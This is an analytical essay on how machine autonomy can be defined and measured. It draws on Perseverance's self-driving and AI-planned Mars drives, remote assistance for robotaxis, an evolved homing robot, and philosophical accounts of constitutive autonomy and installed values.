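The two figures probably measure different things. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the mission used AutoNav to "evaluate" 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. A later paper by ENav's developers, quoted by IFLScience, also says that about 90% of the driving used ENav "to evaluate the terrain". But a rover can map the terrain while it follows a path sent from Earth, and in unguarded mode the map doesn't affect where it goes. If the 90% includes such stretches, some 6 kilometres of the "autonomous" driving followed a path that people had chosen. Three quarters is the better estimate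 of how much of the driving followed a path the rover chose.

Either share is far above that of earlier rovers. Opportunity, the previous record holder, evaluated only 2.4 kilometres with its navigation software in 14 years, about 5% of the total distance it drove. Perseverance passed Opportunity's total distance on 11 October 2026, when it reached 45.22 kilometres, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*.

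### A route written by software

In December 2025, JPL tried handing a different part of the work, the planning that people do on Earth, to Anthropic's generative AI model Claude. Claude set the waypoints for drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. NASA reports that the model analysed images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables.

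NASA's article describes the route as planned "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes more human involvement. JPL's engineers gave the model data and lessons from years of driving, reviewed its plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images that the model had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more precisely than the model had. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its model look capable, so its account of the corrections is credible. The engineers' estimate that the method will halve planning time, which Anthropic also reports, is a forecast rather than a measurement.

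The rover itself did not become more autonomous. As on other drives, it had waypoints in its memory and used its own software to evaluate paths between them. It would have done the same things if a person had written the same commands. But the planning program did work that people used to do. According to *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025), autonomy lies in that sort of replacement. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum's autonomy lies in replacing a person's directions about when and where to vacuum, rather than in the vacuuming itself. On this view, the planning program gained some autonomy, and so did the larger system made up of the program and the rover.

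How much the larger system gained depends partly on when its run starts. If the run starts when the wheels turn, the engineers' review was part of the preparation, but if it starts when the model begins to plan, the engineers changed the route during the run, which is an on-line intervention.

The rover would have been no more autonomous even if the engineers had sent the model's route to Mars without reviewing it and the rover had followed that route in unguarded mode. People would have decided much less about that drive than about the one on Summerland Trail, but the rover would still have been carrying out a plan made elsewhere.

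### Whether the decisions have only moved

David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that autonomy moves human decisions to other times and places rather than removing them. Much of Perseverance's history supports him. When the rover landed, its navigation software, AutoNav, would not let it climb at a tilt of more than 16 degrees. Engineers had based this limit on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. The limit caused little trouble on the crater floor, but in the spring of 2024 the rover reached steeper and rockier ground, and for two months it could not use AutoNav at all. Each time the software had rejected a steep slope before then, it was applying a decision that people on Earth had made years earlier.

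Mindell's thesis fits the unguarded drive well, because a planner chose the path and the rover carried out her choice later on Mars. His thesis explains the record drive less well, because nobody on Earth had decided on which side of each rock the rover would pass, so there was no human decision to relocate. Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* reports that in 2023 Perseverance crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, where it found hazards that did not show up in satellite images. The planners had mapped out the general route but could not have planned for rocks they had never seen. Maimone, who helps run the rover's robotic operations, describes the rover as "making its own decisions about the path".

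People set the goal, the limits and the scoring rule for the record drive earlier and elsewhere, but they did not decide each turn. The planner of the unguarded drive could have said beforehand which way the rover would turn at a certain point, because her plan specified it, while the planner of the record drive could have said only that the rover would take whichever safe path scored best. Someone who agrees with Mindell could argue that engineers decided every turn indirectly when they decided how ENav compares paths. But like the robot vacuum's makers, they had fixed a rule for choosing a path, not the path itself.

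People can also influence a machine without taking over its choices. Wheeler's chapter *Autonomy* borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that one can sometimes control a self-controlling thing through the outside factors it responds to, without undermining its claim to autonomy. A planner who marks a keep-out zone does something similar by changing the map and leaving ENav to find a way round. Mindell's thesis still holds in a weaker form, which is that autonomy changes what people do without making them unnecessary. Their role is easier to see over a longer period than in a single drive.

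### One drive, one sol or the whole mission

During the record drive, Perseverance went for more than four hours without human input. It also operates for a whole sol without human input if we start the run after the day's commands have arrived. If we count from midnight to midnight, the commands arrive during the run and count as a large intervention, because they determine the day's work.

Some runs without human input last longer than a sol. In September 2023, NASA reported that the rover's longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres. Its record for a single sol was then 347.7 metres, so this drive must have taken at least three sols. Engineers hope to lengthen such runs by having the rover correct its own position estimate, which becomes less certain as it drives. It first did so in February 2026, by matching its images to an orbital map that the team had sent in December. Maimone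 and colleagues expect this ability to allow drives of about a kilometre on a single plan.

Over the whole mission, however, Perseverance is far from autonomous by the on-line criterion. A team of up to 60 engineers has controlled and maintained its driving, arm and sampling systems. When AutoNav was new, JPL wrote that the team would be "ready to intervene when needed", and the team has often intervened between drives. In late 2024, for example, the rover crossed ground so featureless that it often could not measure its own movement from images, which cut two drives short. Before the next drive, planners disabled the automatic stop and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres.

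They have also changed the software. A version that the rover began using in August 2025 contained 14 changes related to its mobility, 12 of them to ENav. This update is part of the preparation for every later drive, but for the mission as a whole it is an on-line intervention. The choice of run therefore also affects what counts as the designer's prior decisions. If the run is the whole mission, only decisions made before it began count as prior. Those decisions left most of the eventual route open, but other people on Earth later decided much of the rest.

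In January 2025, wildfires near Los Angeles closed JPL to all but emergency staff, and the Perseverance mission suspended operations for twelve days. The rover could already steer itself around rocks for hours at a time, but it still depended on its operators for each new destination.

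## Driverless taxis with remote human helpers

A radio signal takes a fraction of a second to travel between a driverless taxi and a control room, so people can influence the taxi while it drives, which they cannot do with a Mars rover. The company that runs the taxi decides how much they do so. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, says its remote staff give advice and do not steer. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car in rare cases and puts a safety driver behind the wheel of some of its taxis. Both companies call their service autonomous, and whether they are right depends on what counts as human intervention.

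In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their vehicles remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, reports that all seven rely on remote staff and that all seven refused to disclose how often those staff intervene. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from the driverless truck company Aurora, explains the distinction most of the companies rely on. Remote assistants may give a vehicle information or advice, but they may not steer or brake. The vehicle's own system decides whether and how to act on a suggestion.

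### Who steers

When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, its software sends a request to a pool of remote staff, whom Waymo calls agents. An agent certified for that kind of request looks at the scene and answers, perhaps by suggesting a path round an obstacle, and the car can reject the answer. Some requests are simpler, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the car keeps driving in the meantime. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

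Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. About half the agents work in the Philippines. The ratio is only a rough guide, because some cars are parked at any given time and Waymo keeps its own operator-to-vehicle ratio confidential. The fleet has also grown since February, to roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

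Waymo's February figures put an upper limit on how much help the agents give. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week, which leaves less than 106 seconds of an agent's time per ride. The true average must be lower, since agents spend some of their time waiting for requests and some on work unrelated to driving. But the average is a poor measure of how much the help matters, because an agent can decide which way a car goes in a few seconds.

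By Waymo's account, none of the 70 agents watches a car until the car sends a request, so they provide no on-line supervision between requests. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the agents as "overseeing" the fleet, which is inaccurate if Waymo's account is right.

Waymo's cars do their own steering. According to The Blaze, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told the Senate in February that remote staff "do not remotely drive the vehicles", though he agreed that they help the cars through difficult situations. Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

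Most of this account comes from Waymo, which has a commercial interest in making its cars look self-sufficient. Its claim that the cars can refuse bad advice is only partly true. Markey's office cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The worker did not steer the car, but the incorrect information probably caused it to pass the bus.

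Tesla gives its remote staff more power. In its reply, Tesla says they can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less, and can't drive faster than 10. Five of Tesla's crash reports to the federal road safety regulator involve a car under remote control, according to an analysis by the news site Electrek, relayed in UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*. In Austin in July 2025, for example, a remote operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour.

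Tesla's supervision also varies by place. All its robotaxis in California have safety drivers, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them by August 2026.

### The SAE levels

The industry usually rates driving automation by the levels in J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International. J3016 defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The task doesn't include choosing the destination. The levels depend on who performs the task and who has to respond when the system can't continue.

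| Level | Who drives | Who responds if the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person | A person |
| 1 | A person, while the system either steers or controls the speed | A person |
| 2 | The system steers and controls the speed, while a person watches the road | A person |
| 3 | The system, under certain conditions | A person, when the system requests it |
| 4 | The system, under certain conditions | The system |
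| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

Waymo's taxis are at Level 4. They drive only in certain areas, but inside those areas nobody has to be ready to take over.

J3016 also separates remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the system meets a situation it can't manage. A Level 4 car that receives advice stays at Level 4, because its own system is still driving and could bring the car to a safe stop if no advice came. But a Tesla operator who remotely drives a car out of an alley is performing the driving task.

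The SAE levels rank what people have to do during a trip and leave out how much they settled beforehand in maps, rules and training. Understanding Robots compares two services in San Francisco, Waymo and Zoox. Waymo takes passengers across the city, while Zoox limits riders outside its invitation-only programme to trips from its own storefront to one of about a dozen hand-picked destinations. Zoox has settled far more about those trips in advance, but both services are at Level 4 because they run without a human driver. SAE advises against the word "autonomous", partly because the cars follow algorithms and users' commands rather than govern themselves. That is close to the reason for the design-independence criterion, but it doesn't affect a car's level.

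Remote help on one trip can also prepare the cars for later trips. Motional, another of the seven companies, told Markey that it can train its system on paths its remote staff have reviewed. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. These are shares, so they don't show that the total number of interactions fell. But Motional attributes the change to better lane-changing and avoidance, so the cars apparently now handle on their own many obstacles that used to need a person. If the reviewed paths contributed to this improvement, Motional has moved some human control to before the run, as happens with the Mars rovers.

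A single level for a whole vehicle also hides differences between its tasks. *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, sets out the engineer Tom Sheridan's ten-step scale, on which the human does everything at step 1 and the computer ignores the human at step 10. It also cites Miller and Parasuraman's point that a score for a whole machine is an average over its tasks. A May Mobility car may propose a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved behaviour and wait for a person to approve it, much as some software agents do, which is step 5. The same car brakes for a child without consulting anyone, which is near the top of the scale.

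### How much of a person's time a robot takes

Researchers in human-robot interaction measure human involvement during operation more directly. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably while nobody attends to it, and interaction time (IT) is how long each human contact takes. If the two alternate, the robot needs a person for a fraction IT/(IT + NT) of the time, called its attention demand. One person can then serve (IT + NT)/IT robots, a number called fan-out.

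If a taxi drives for 39 minutes and then needs a remote worker for 1 minute, its attention demand is 1/(1 + 39) = 2.5%, and one worker can serve 40 such taxis. The similarity to Waymo's ratio of about 43 means little, because that ratio reflects how many people Waymo employs, not how often its cars need them.

If each taxi needs help 2.5% of the time, one person could manage at most 40 taxis, and only if no two needed help at once. If the taxis needed help independently, two or more of the 40 would need it at the same time about 26% of the time. A company has to hire extra staff, share its staff among many cars, as Waymo does, or let the cars wait.

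These measures do separate a driverless taxi from one with a safety driver. If a safety driver has to watch the road for the whole trip, the car can't work unattended, so its neglect time is zero, its attention demand is 100% and its fan-out is 1. This is true even if the safety driver never touches the controls.

A shuttle that runs back and forth on a fixed track can have the same attention demand and fan-out as the taxi. If a door jams every 39 minutes and an attendant spends a minute freeing it, the shuttle's attention demand is 2.5% and its fan-out is 40. Its engineers settled its route when they laid the track, while the taxi's software chooses lanes and gaps in traffic that no engineer foresaw. IT and NT don't measure this difference, so anyone who uses neglect time alone has to call the two equally autonomous. Antsaklis could separate them by the uncertainties they cope with.

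A simpler machine can even have a longer neglect time than a more capable one. If the taxi moved to a city with more roadworks, it might need help every 20 minutes and score worse than the shuttle, even with the same software. A neglect time is meaningful only when the surroundings and the standard of acceptable work are specified.

### Nobody intervened, nobody needed to, nobody could

"The taxi drove without human intervention" may mean that no one intervened, that no one needed to, or that no one could. The table applies these three readings to five trips, assuming that the taxi's goal is to finish each trip.

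| What happens | None occurred | None needed | None possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taxi finishes its trip without sending a request | Yes | Yes | No |
| A nervous safety driver brakes just before the car would have braked | No | Yes | No |
| A taxi waits all night behind a parked lorry, and nobody helps | Yes | No | No |
| An empty taxi loses its radio link and finishes its trip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
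| An empty taxi loses its radio link and gets stuck | Yes | No | Yes |

The easiest question to answer is whether anyone intervened, because the companies log what their remote staff do. But if autonomy only requires that no one intervened, the taxi behind the lorry counts as fully autonomous, and a company could make its whole fleet count as autonomous by removing the remote staff. The answer also depends on the choice of run, as it did for the rovers, since many single trips probably involve no intervention, while a fleet's week almost certainly involves many.

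Counting only the interventions that a machine needs, as Antsaklis does, avoids these results. In *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) similarly define autonomy as an agent's ability to minimise the need for human supervision and to act alone. They then say that "pure autonomy" consists in not using the relationship with the operator, which is closer to saying that no intervention occurred. The two definitions give different answers when an operator helps a machine that would have managed without help. This can happen with Waymo's cars, which may send a request even when they could confidently proceed.

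Whether a vehicle needs human help depends on its goal. If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. It can then stay safe without help, but it may well need help to deliver its load. A company's claim that its vehicles operate safely without remote staff doesn't cover delivery, which also matters to a customer waiting for the load. The need for help also depends on the standard of performance expected. Mercier and colleagues cite studies in which human intervention significantly improved an agent's performance over time, compared with leaving it alone. Such an agent needs help to perform well, though perhaps not to perform passably.

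It is also hard to observe how much a car needs supervision. Understanding Robots notes that human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so a hundred flawless rides are weak evidence that a car can do without supervision. A safety driver weakens the evidence further, because a company can let a car drive more assertively when someone can correct it. The best test is to remove the safety driver and see what happens over a very long distance. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to July 2026. Those miles still included remote help, and outsiders can't tell how much the cars needed it without knowing how often it changed what the cars did.

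The strictest reading of autonomy, that no human could have intervened, suits a Mars rover in the middle of a drive but gives odd results for a taxi. Under this reading, cutting a taxi's aerial would make the taxi more autonomous, though it would drive no better and would get stuck more often. Mercier and colleagues treat lost contact more sensibly, as a reason why an agent must be able to act alone. Losing contact shows whether a machine has that ability but doesn't create it. The strictest reading measures how much power people keep over the machine, which matters a great deal for safety, but a company can reduce that power without improving the machine.

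"None needed" is therefore the most useful reading for taxis, as long as whoever uses it states the goal and the standard. It is also the closest to SAE's approach, which bases a car's level on what its design requires of people rather than what they do on a particular trip.

### Passengers and police officers

No city taxi could be autonomous if every human input that changes what it does counted as an on-line intervention. A passenger changing her destination would be intervening, and so would a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

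The same problem is sharper for social robots, which are built to deal with people. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* lists conversing, recognising emotions and keeping up relationships among the abilities that can make a robot social. If every human input counted as intervention, a robot in conversation would lose autonomy with each reply it received. But the framework's definition of autonomy excludes only external intervention in the robot's tasks, and conversation is this robot's task. People can therefore interact with a machine without intervening in its work.

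One way to separate interaction from intervention is to ask whether the person does part of the machine's job. The passenger doesn't, because she only says what the job is. The pedestrian and a police officer directing traffic are part of the surroundings that any driver has to handle. A remote agent who picks a path round a parked lorry makes a judgement that a driver would normally make, so she intervenes, even though the car steers. Tesla's remote staff can change a car's destination, which is interaction if they are passing on the passenger's wishes and intervention if they are getting the car out of trouble.

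Aurora reasonably objects by comparing its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The comparison is fair for information such as a road closure, since a trucker who hears about one from a dispatcher is still driving for himself. It is less convincing when the remote worker chooses the path around an obstacle that the vehicle's cameras can see, because a trucker who needed that sort of help several times a day would not seem very independent.

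People seem to react differently to machines that a person is steering. Kim and colleagues cite research in which users who fully controlled a robot from a distance tended to see it as a tool rather than a colleague, while users of robots that worked independently tended to see them as agents with intentions and goals of their own. Part of the reason may be that people who control a robot themselves know exactly where its decisions come from, which a taxi passenger usually doesn't. If her car stopped and a remote worker drove it at walking pace for a minute, she might notice only that it had started moving again.

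## A robot whose behaviour was evolved

If a robot lacks autonomy because its designers decided its behaviour in advance, they could try deciding less of it. Researchers in evolutionary robotics do this by evolving control programs instead of writing them. They start with random controllers, test each one in a robot, score its behaviour, and make the next generation from altered copies of the better ones. Nolfi and Floreano, who wrote a book on the method, describe the robots as developing their own skills "without human intervention". Engineers mostly use that phrase for a machine in operation, but here it also covers the development of the machine's behaviour.

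### Ten days in a dark room

The best-known case for this question comes from Floreano and Mondada's *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996). Their robot was a Khepera, a round, two-wheeled machine 55 millimetres across and weighing 70 grams. They put it in a walled arena of 40 by 45 centimetres. A tower of small lamps in one corner was the only light in the room, and they painted the floor beneath it black, out to a radius of about 8 centimetres, to represent a battery charger.

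A full charge of the simulated battery lasted 50 steps of the controller, or about 20 seconds, and the battery recharged fully at once when the robot drove onto the black patch. Each controller's trial ended when the charge ran out, or after 150 steps if the robot kept recharging.

Each controller was a small neural network, a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Its twelve inputs were eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a floor-brightness sensor and a battery gauge. These fed five "hidden" units, which also received their own previous outputs and so had a kind of short-term memory. The hidden units drove two motor units, one for each wheel. Floreano and Mondada fixed this layout, and evolution could change only 102 numbers: 60 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, 25 among the hidden units, 10 from the hidden units to the motors,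 and 7 thresholds.

Each generation consisted of 100 such lists of numbers, tried one at a time in the same Khepera. A workstation then copied the lists in proportion to their scores, swapped segments between some pairs, and altered about a fifth of the numbers by small random amounts. No controller changed during its trial. The experiment ran for 240 generations, or 24,000 trials, over ten days.

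At each step a robot earned

Φ = V(1 − i),

where V is the average speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Driving fast and staying away from walls therefore scores well. The robot earned nothing while it was on the black patch. Floreano and Mondada added up its points and divided the total by 150, the maximum number of steps.

The formula does not include the charger, and a robot could have done reasonably well at each step by spinning in the middle of the arena. But the best robot of the last generation repeatedly drove off the charger, crossed the arena at nearly full speed, and came back when its battery was down to about a tenth, enough for roughly five more steps.

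### Why returning paid

The formula scores single steps, but the workstation selected controllers by their totals, and a robot that recharged had more steps in which to earn points. If two robots both earn 0.6 a step, one that never recharges lasts 50 steps and scores 50 × 0.6 / 150 = 0.2. One that lives for all 150 steps, but earns nothing during the six it spends on the black patch, scores 144 × 0.6 / 150 = 0.576, nearly three times as much. The scoring procedure as a whole therefore rewarded returning heavily, although the formula gave no points for it. Floreano and Mondada acknowledge this advantage, and Seth, who repeated the experiment in simulation, gives the same explanation in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*.

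The division by 150 affects which behaviour selection favours. If Floreano and Mondada had divided each total by the number of steps the robot lived, the robot that never recharged would have scored 0.6 and the one that recharged would still have scored 0.576. Selection would then have slightly favoured robots that ignored the charger.

In the early generations, some robots with random controllers presumably drove over the black patch by luck, so they lived longer and their controllers were copied more often. The best robots' lifetimes rose over the generations, and in roughly the last 90 generations these robots also spent less time on the patch, where they scored nothing.

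Floreano and Mondada also tested whether the final robot responded to its battery level. They placed it at four points equally far from the charger. With a full battery it avoided the charger, and with a nearly empty one it drove straight there. One hidden unit had low activity for most of a trip, then became increasingly active from when the charge reached a critical level until the robot arrived. When the experimenters switched off the lamps, the robot ended up driving in circles, probably in search of the light.

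These tests are needed because a robot can keep returning to a charger without keeping track of its battery. Seth evolved some robots in a simulation with a lot of random noise and others in one with very little. Both kinds scored well and kept finding the charger. But the low-noise robots only drove in straight lines and turned at walls, which occasionally took them past the charger's corner. When Seth removed the walls, one of them reached the charger only once in a series of tests. An observer who saw only the normal trips could easily have concluded that it was looking after itself.

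### What the experimenters still decided

Nolfi and Floreano's complaint about agents whose conduct the experimenter largely dictates is older than their book of 2000. Floreano and Mondada make it in almost the same words in 1996, and they make it about evolved robots. Their target is the method of an earlier experiment of their own, in which a Khepera learned to drive round a narrow corridor. The formula there was

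Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i),

where Δv is the difference between the speeds of the two wheels. The extra factor rewards driving straight, so the experimenters had written most of the behaviour they wanted into the score. Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics* describes the general pattern: the more components a formula has, the more it constrains what evolves.

Even the corridor formula left some of the robots' behaviour open. The robots evolved to drive with the end that had more sensors facing forward, because those that went the other way tended to get stuck in corners that their two rear sensors could not detect. They also cruised at about three quarters of full speed, which nobody had specified. The homing experiment left much more open, but the experimenters still decided a lot.

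| | What the experimenters fixed | What evolution settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Body** | Wheels and sensors, including the battery gauge | Which direction to drive in |
| **Controller** | The units and their connections | 102 weights and thresholds |
| **Arena** | Walls, black patch, lamps above the patch | Which of these to respond to, and how |
| **Battery** | 50 steps per charge, instant recharging, a limit of 150 steps | When to return |
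| **Selection** | The formula, the division by 150, the rules for copying and altering | Nothing |

The homing experiment answers much of the complaint. Nobody told the robot to return to the charger, or when, or by which route, and Floreano and Mondada had to study the network much as physiologists study an animal's brain to find out how it managed. By Kim and colleagues' standard of non-deterministic autonomy, the robot does well. But its makers arranged conditions that favoured this behaviour. They set up the experiment to see whether a robot would discover the charger, gave it a battery gauge and a sensor that could detect the charging patch, and marked the spot with a lamp.

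The individual robot never received its score and learned nothing during its life, so all the improvement came from the selection procedure. Floreano and Mondada therefore give it too much credit when they say that it created the sub-goals of finding the charger and returning in time in order to maximise the formula. Each robot inherited its habits, as a digger wasp does, and would have rather little autonomy by Russell and Norvig's latest wording, which mentions learning. It is more plausible that the breeding program as a whole learned something. Floreano's follow-up, *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, reports that a population of homing robots adapted very quickly to important changes in its surroundings.

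The evolved robots did not cope with every change. When Floreano and Mondada put small obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. When they added the obstacles later, after homing had evolved, the best robots reached the charger from very few starting positions, even after almost 1,000 hours. Floreano and Mondada thought robots able to learn during their lives would do better, though somebody would have to design the learning procedure as well.

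They also suggest dropping the formula and copying whichever robots live longest. This would remove their own preference for fast driving, but they would still have decided that staying charged is what keeps a controller in the population.

The on-line criterion is much easier to apply. Nobody intervened in any single trial. If the whole ten days count as one run, people did occasionally enter the room to replace blown light bulbs, which surely affected what evolved. But they were maintaining the robot's surroundings, not driving it, so they did not intervene by the test that separates a taxi's passenger from its remote helper. A cable also connected the Khepera throughout to the workstation that ran its network. Some roboticists reserve "autonomous" for robots that carry their own power and computing, but nobody used the cable to steer the robot.

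### A robot that does not make itself

A deeper objection concerns the robot's identity, meaning whatever makes it a single thing that lasts over time. Froese and colleagues distinguish behavioural autonomy from constitutive autonomy. A system has behavioural autonomy if it deals with its surroundings in a stable or flexible way, even if a designer imposed its identity. It has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains itself.

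One of their examples of an imposed identity is the unit of selection in evolutionary robotics, which the homing experiment illustrates. The 24,000 "robots" were lists of numbers that shared one body, and the experimenters' software determined where one individual ended and the next began. When an individual died, the Khepera was unharmed because it always drew its electricity from the cable, and the workstation loaded the next list.

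In 1979 the biologist Francisco Varela gave the constitutive idea an influential form with his closure thesis, which Froese and colleagues quote: "every autonomous system is organizationally closed". This means that the processes that make up the system keep one another going and together separate it from everything else. In a living cell, the standard example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together to react. A closed system can still need things from outside, as a cell needs food. Di Paolo and Iizuka add that the system must be precarious, meaning that its processes would tend to run down if the others stopped.

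A Khepera fails this test completely. Its wheels do not renew its sensors, its network does not repair its wheels, and it would still be a Khepera after a month switched off. If Floreano and Mondada had also evolved the body and discarded the formula, the robot would still have failed, as all ordinary robots do, because the closure thesis concerns how a system stays in existence, not how much of its behaviour somebody programmed.

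The thesis also implies, surprisingly, that a fully designed system can be autonomous. If a chemist designed an artificial cell down to the last reaction and assembled it, and the cell then kept itself going, it could have a great deal of constitutive autonomy while doing exactly what the chemist had foreseen. Varela thought that people could in principle make self-producing systems "at will". The evolved Khepera has no constitutive autonomy, even though its designers had to work out afterwards what it was doing. Constitutive autonomy is therefore more than an extreme form of design-independence.

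Varela's followers disagree about whether a system can be partly autonomous in this sense. Varela held that a system cannot partly produce itself. Mark Bickhard, whom Froese and colleagues also cite, counts a system as autonomous to the extent that it actively contributes to its own persistence, which comes in kinds and degrees. For example, a robot that drives to its charger contributes a little to its own persistence.

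### Whether the goal of staying charged is the robot's own

Haselager's proposal in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2005) relies on contributions of this modest kind. He suggests that a goal belongs to a system because of its body and the body's continuing effort to keep itself stable. Biologists call this stability homeostasis, as when an animal keeps its temperature, water and energy within the limits it needs to survive. The Institutional Robotics post *Autonomy* explains that, on this view, a robot that regulates its energy has a goal of its own because success or failure makes a difference to the robot, even though it is not free to give the goal up. This is plausible for people, whose hunger is their own even though they don't choose to need food.

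The homing Khepera is a less perfect example than it looks, because its battery was simulated and a cable kept its body supplied with power. Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery for a practical reason. The real one lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, so using it would have stretched the same experiment to about six years. A real battery would have given the robot's body more of a stake in getting back, though still not much of one, since a robot with a flat battery, unlike a starved animal, can be revived.

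The robot vacuum cleaner has a real battery and drives to its dock when the charge runs low, following a rule that engineers wrote. If a goal is a machine's own whenever the behaviour keeps its body running, then staying charged is the vacuum's own goal, and an engineer can give a machine a goal of its own with a line of code. That condition seems too easy to meet. If the rule must also come from the machine's own efforts, the vacuum doesn't qualify, but neither does the evolved Khepera, whose rule came from the selection of earlier controllers.

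According to the post, Haselager answers that evolution adds to a robot's autonomy because the programmer steps back from designing the behaviour, and that evolving the body and controller together would add more. This is reasonable, but it means that autonomy depends on the origin of the behaviour as well as the body's stability, and the design-independence criterion was about that origin. His proposal also covers only some of a machine's goals. Even if staying charged is the vacuum's own goal, it cleans the floor for somebody else.

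Barandiaran, in *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy*, looks for a position between Varela's and the roboticists'. An animal's metabolism builds and feeds its nervous system but does not determine its moment-to-moment activity. Barandiaran concludes that researchers can represent the body's needs by a few essential variables and study how behaviour keeps those variables within the limits needed for survival. On this approach, a simulated battery can reasonably stand in for a metabolism. The battery is still only a model, though, and Di Paolo and Iizuka point out that a model can help to explain autonomy without being autonomous itself.

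### Tests that every robot fails or nearly every robot passes

Engineers can fairly object that the closure thesis doesn't help them compare robots. The preset clock, the Khepera, Perseverance and a Waymo taxi all fail it equally, so it can't be used to decide which of two machines needs less supervision. This needn't trouble Varela's supporters, because a test for being alive would also give the same result for all four, and nobody would think that test mistaken. But it does mean that constitutive autonomy isn't what engineers are trying to increase when they make a robot more autonomous.

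The behavioural definitions, by contrast, are too broad. Froese and colleagues cite one author whose definition of an autonomous agent covers both humans and thermostats, and who uses the term loosely enough to include a remotely controlled Mars explorer. They worry that such broad usage risks making the concept meaningless.

That worry applies to a yes-or-no test, but behavioural autonomy comes in degrees. Froese and colleagues mention one measure from the mathematics of dynamical systems, the time a system takes to return to its earlier state after a disturbance. For a homing robot, a researcher could count the starting positions from which it reaches the charger. The Khepera did well by that count in an empty arena but badly among obstacles. A scale like this can rank robots even if almost all score above zero, so engineers lose little by giving up a threshold.

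Robots that look after their own bodies might one day make the stricter test informative as well. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Man and Damasio object that defining intelligence as achieving goals leaves open whose goals they are, and argue that an intelligent machine should have an overarching goal of preserving itself. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect a robot that can sense threats to its existence to discover its basic goals and values for itself, without engineers designing them in. The engineers would still have supplied the goal of self-preservation.

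*Mechanicism and Autonomy* (2007) recommends that roboticists copy allostasis, in which a body adjusts its own targets to prepare for what it will need. An allostatic robot might charge before a long trip instead of waiting until its battery is low, as a homeostatic robot would.

Roboticists have built machines that balance two needs, for example by keeping the battery charged without overheating when the charger is in a hot place. Such a robot contributes more to its own persistence than the Khepera did. But people still make its battery and replace its worn parts. It would meet Varela's standard only if its own activity renewed the parts that activity depends on.

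## A person or robot whose values were installed by others

A living person maintains her own body, so she meets Varela's standard, which no existing robot does. Philosophers disagree about whether she can still lose her autonomy when other people install her values. They explore the question through thought experiments about people whom nobody steers and who have all the mental capacities that robots may lack.

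The best-known case comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has examined critically over many years. The dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking of values and erase her competing ones. Neither woman knows about this. Beth then works as hard as Ann, loves it, and fully endorses her new way of life when she reflects on it.

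Once the brainwashers have gone, nobody watches Beth, corrects her or tells her what to write, so by the on-line criterion she is as autonomous as Ann. Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous. Because the two women now have the same relevant psychology, he attributes the difference to how each acquired her values.

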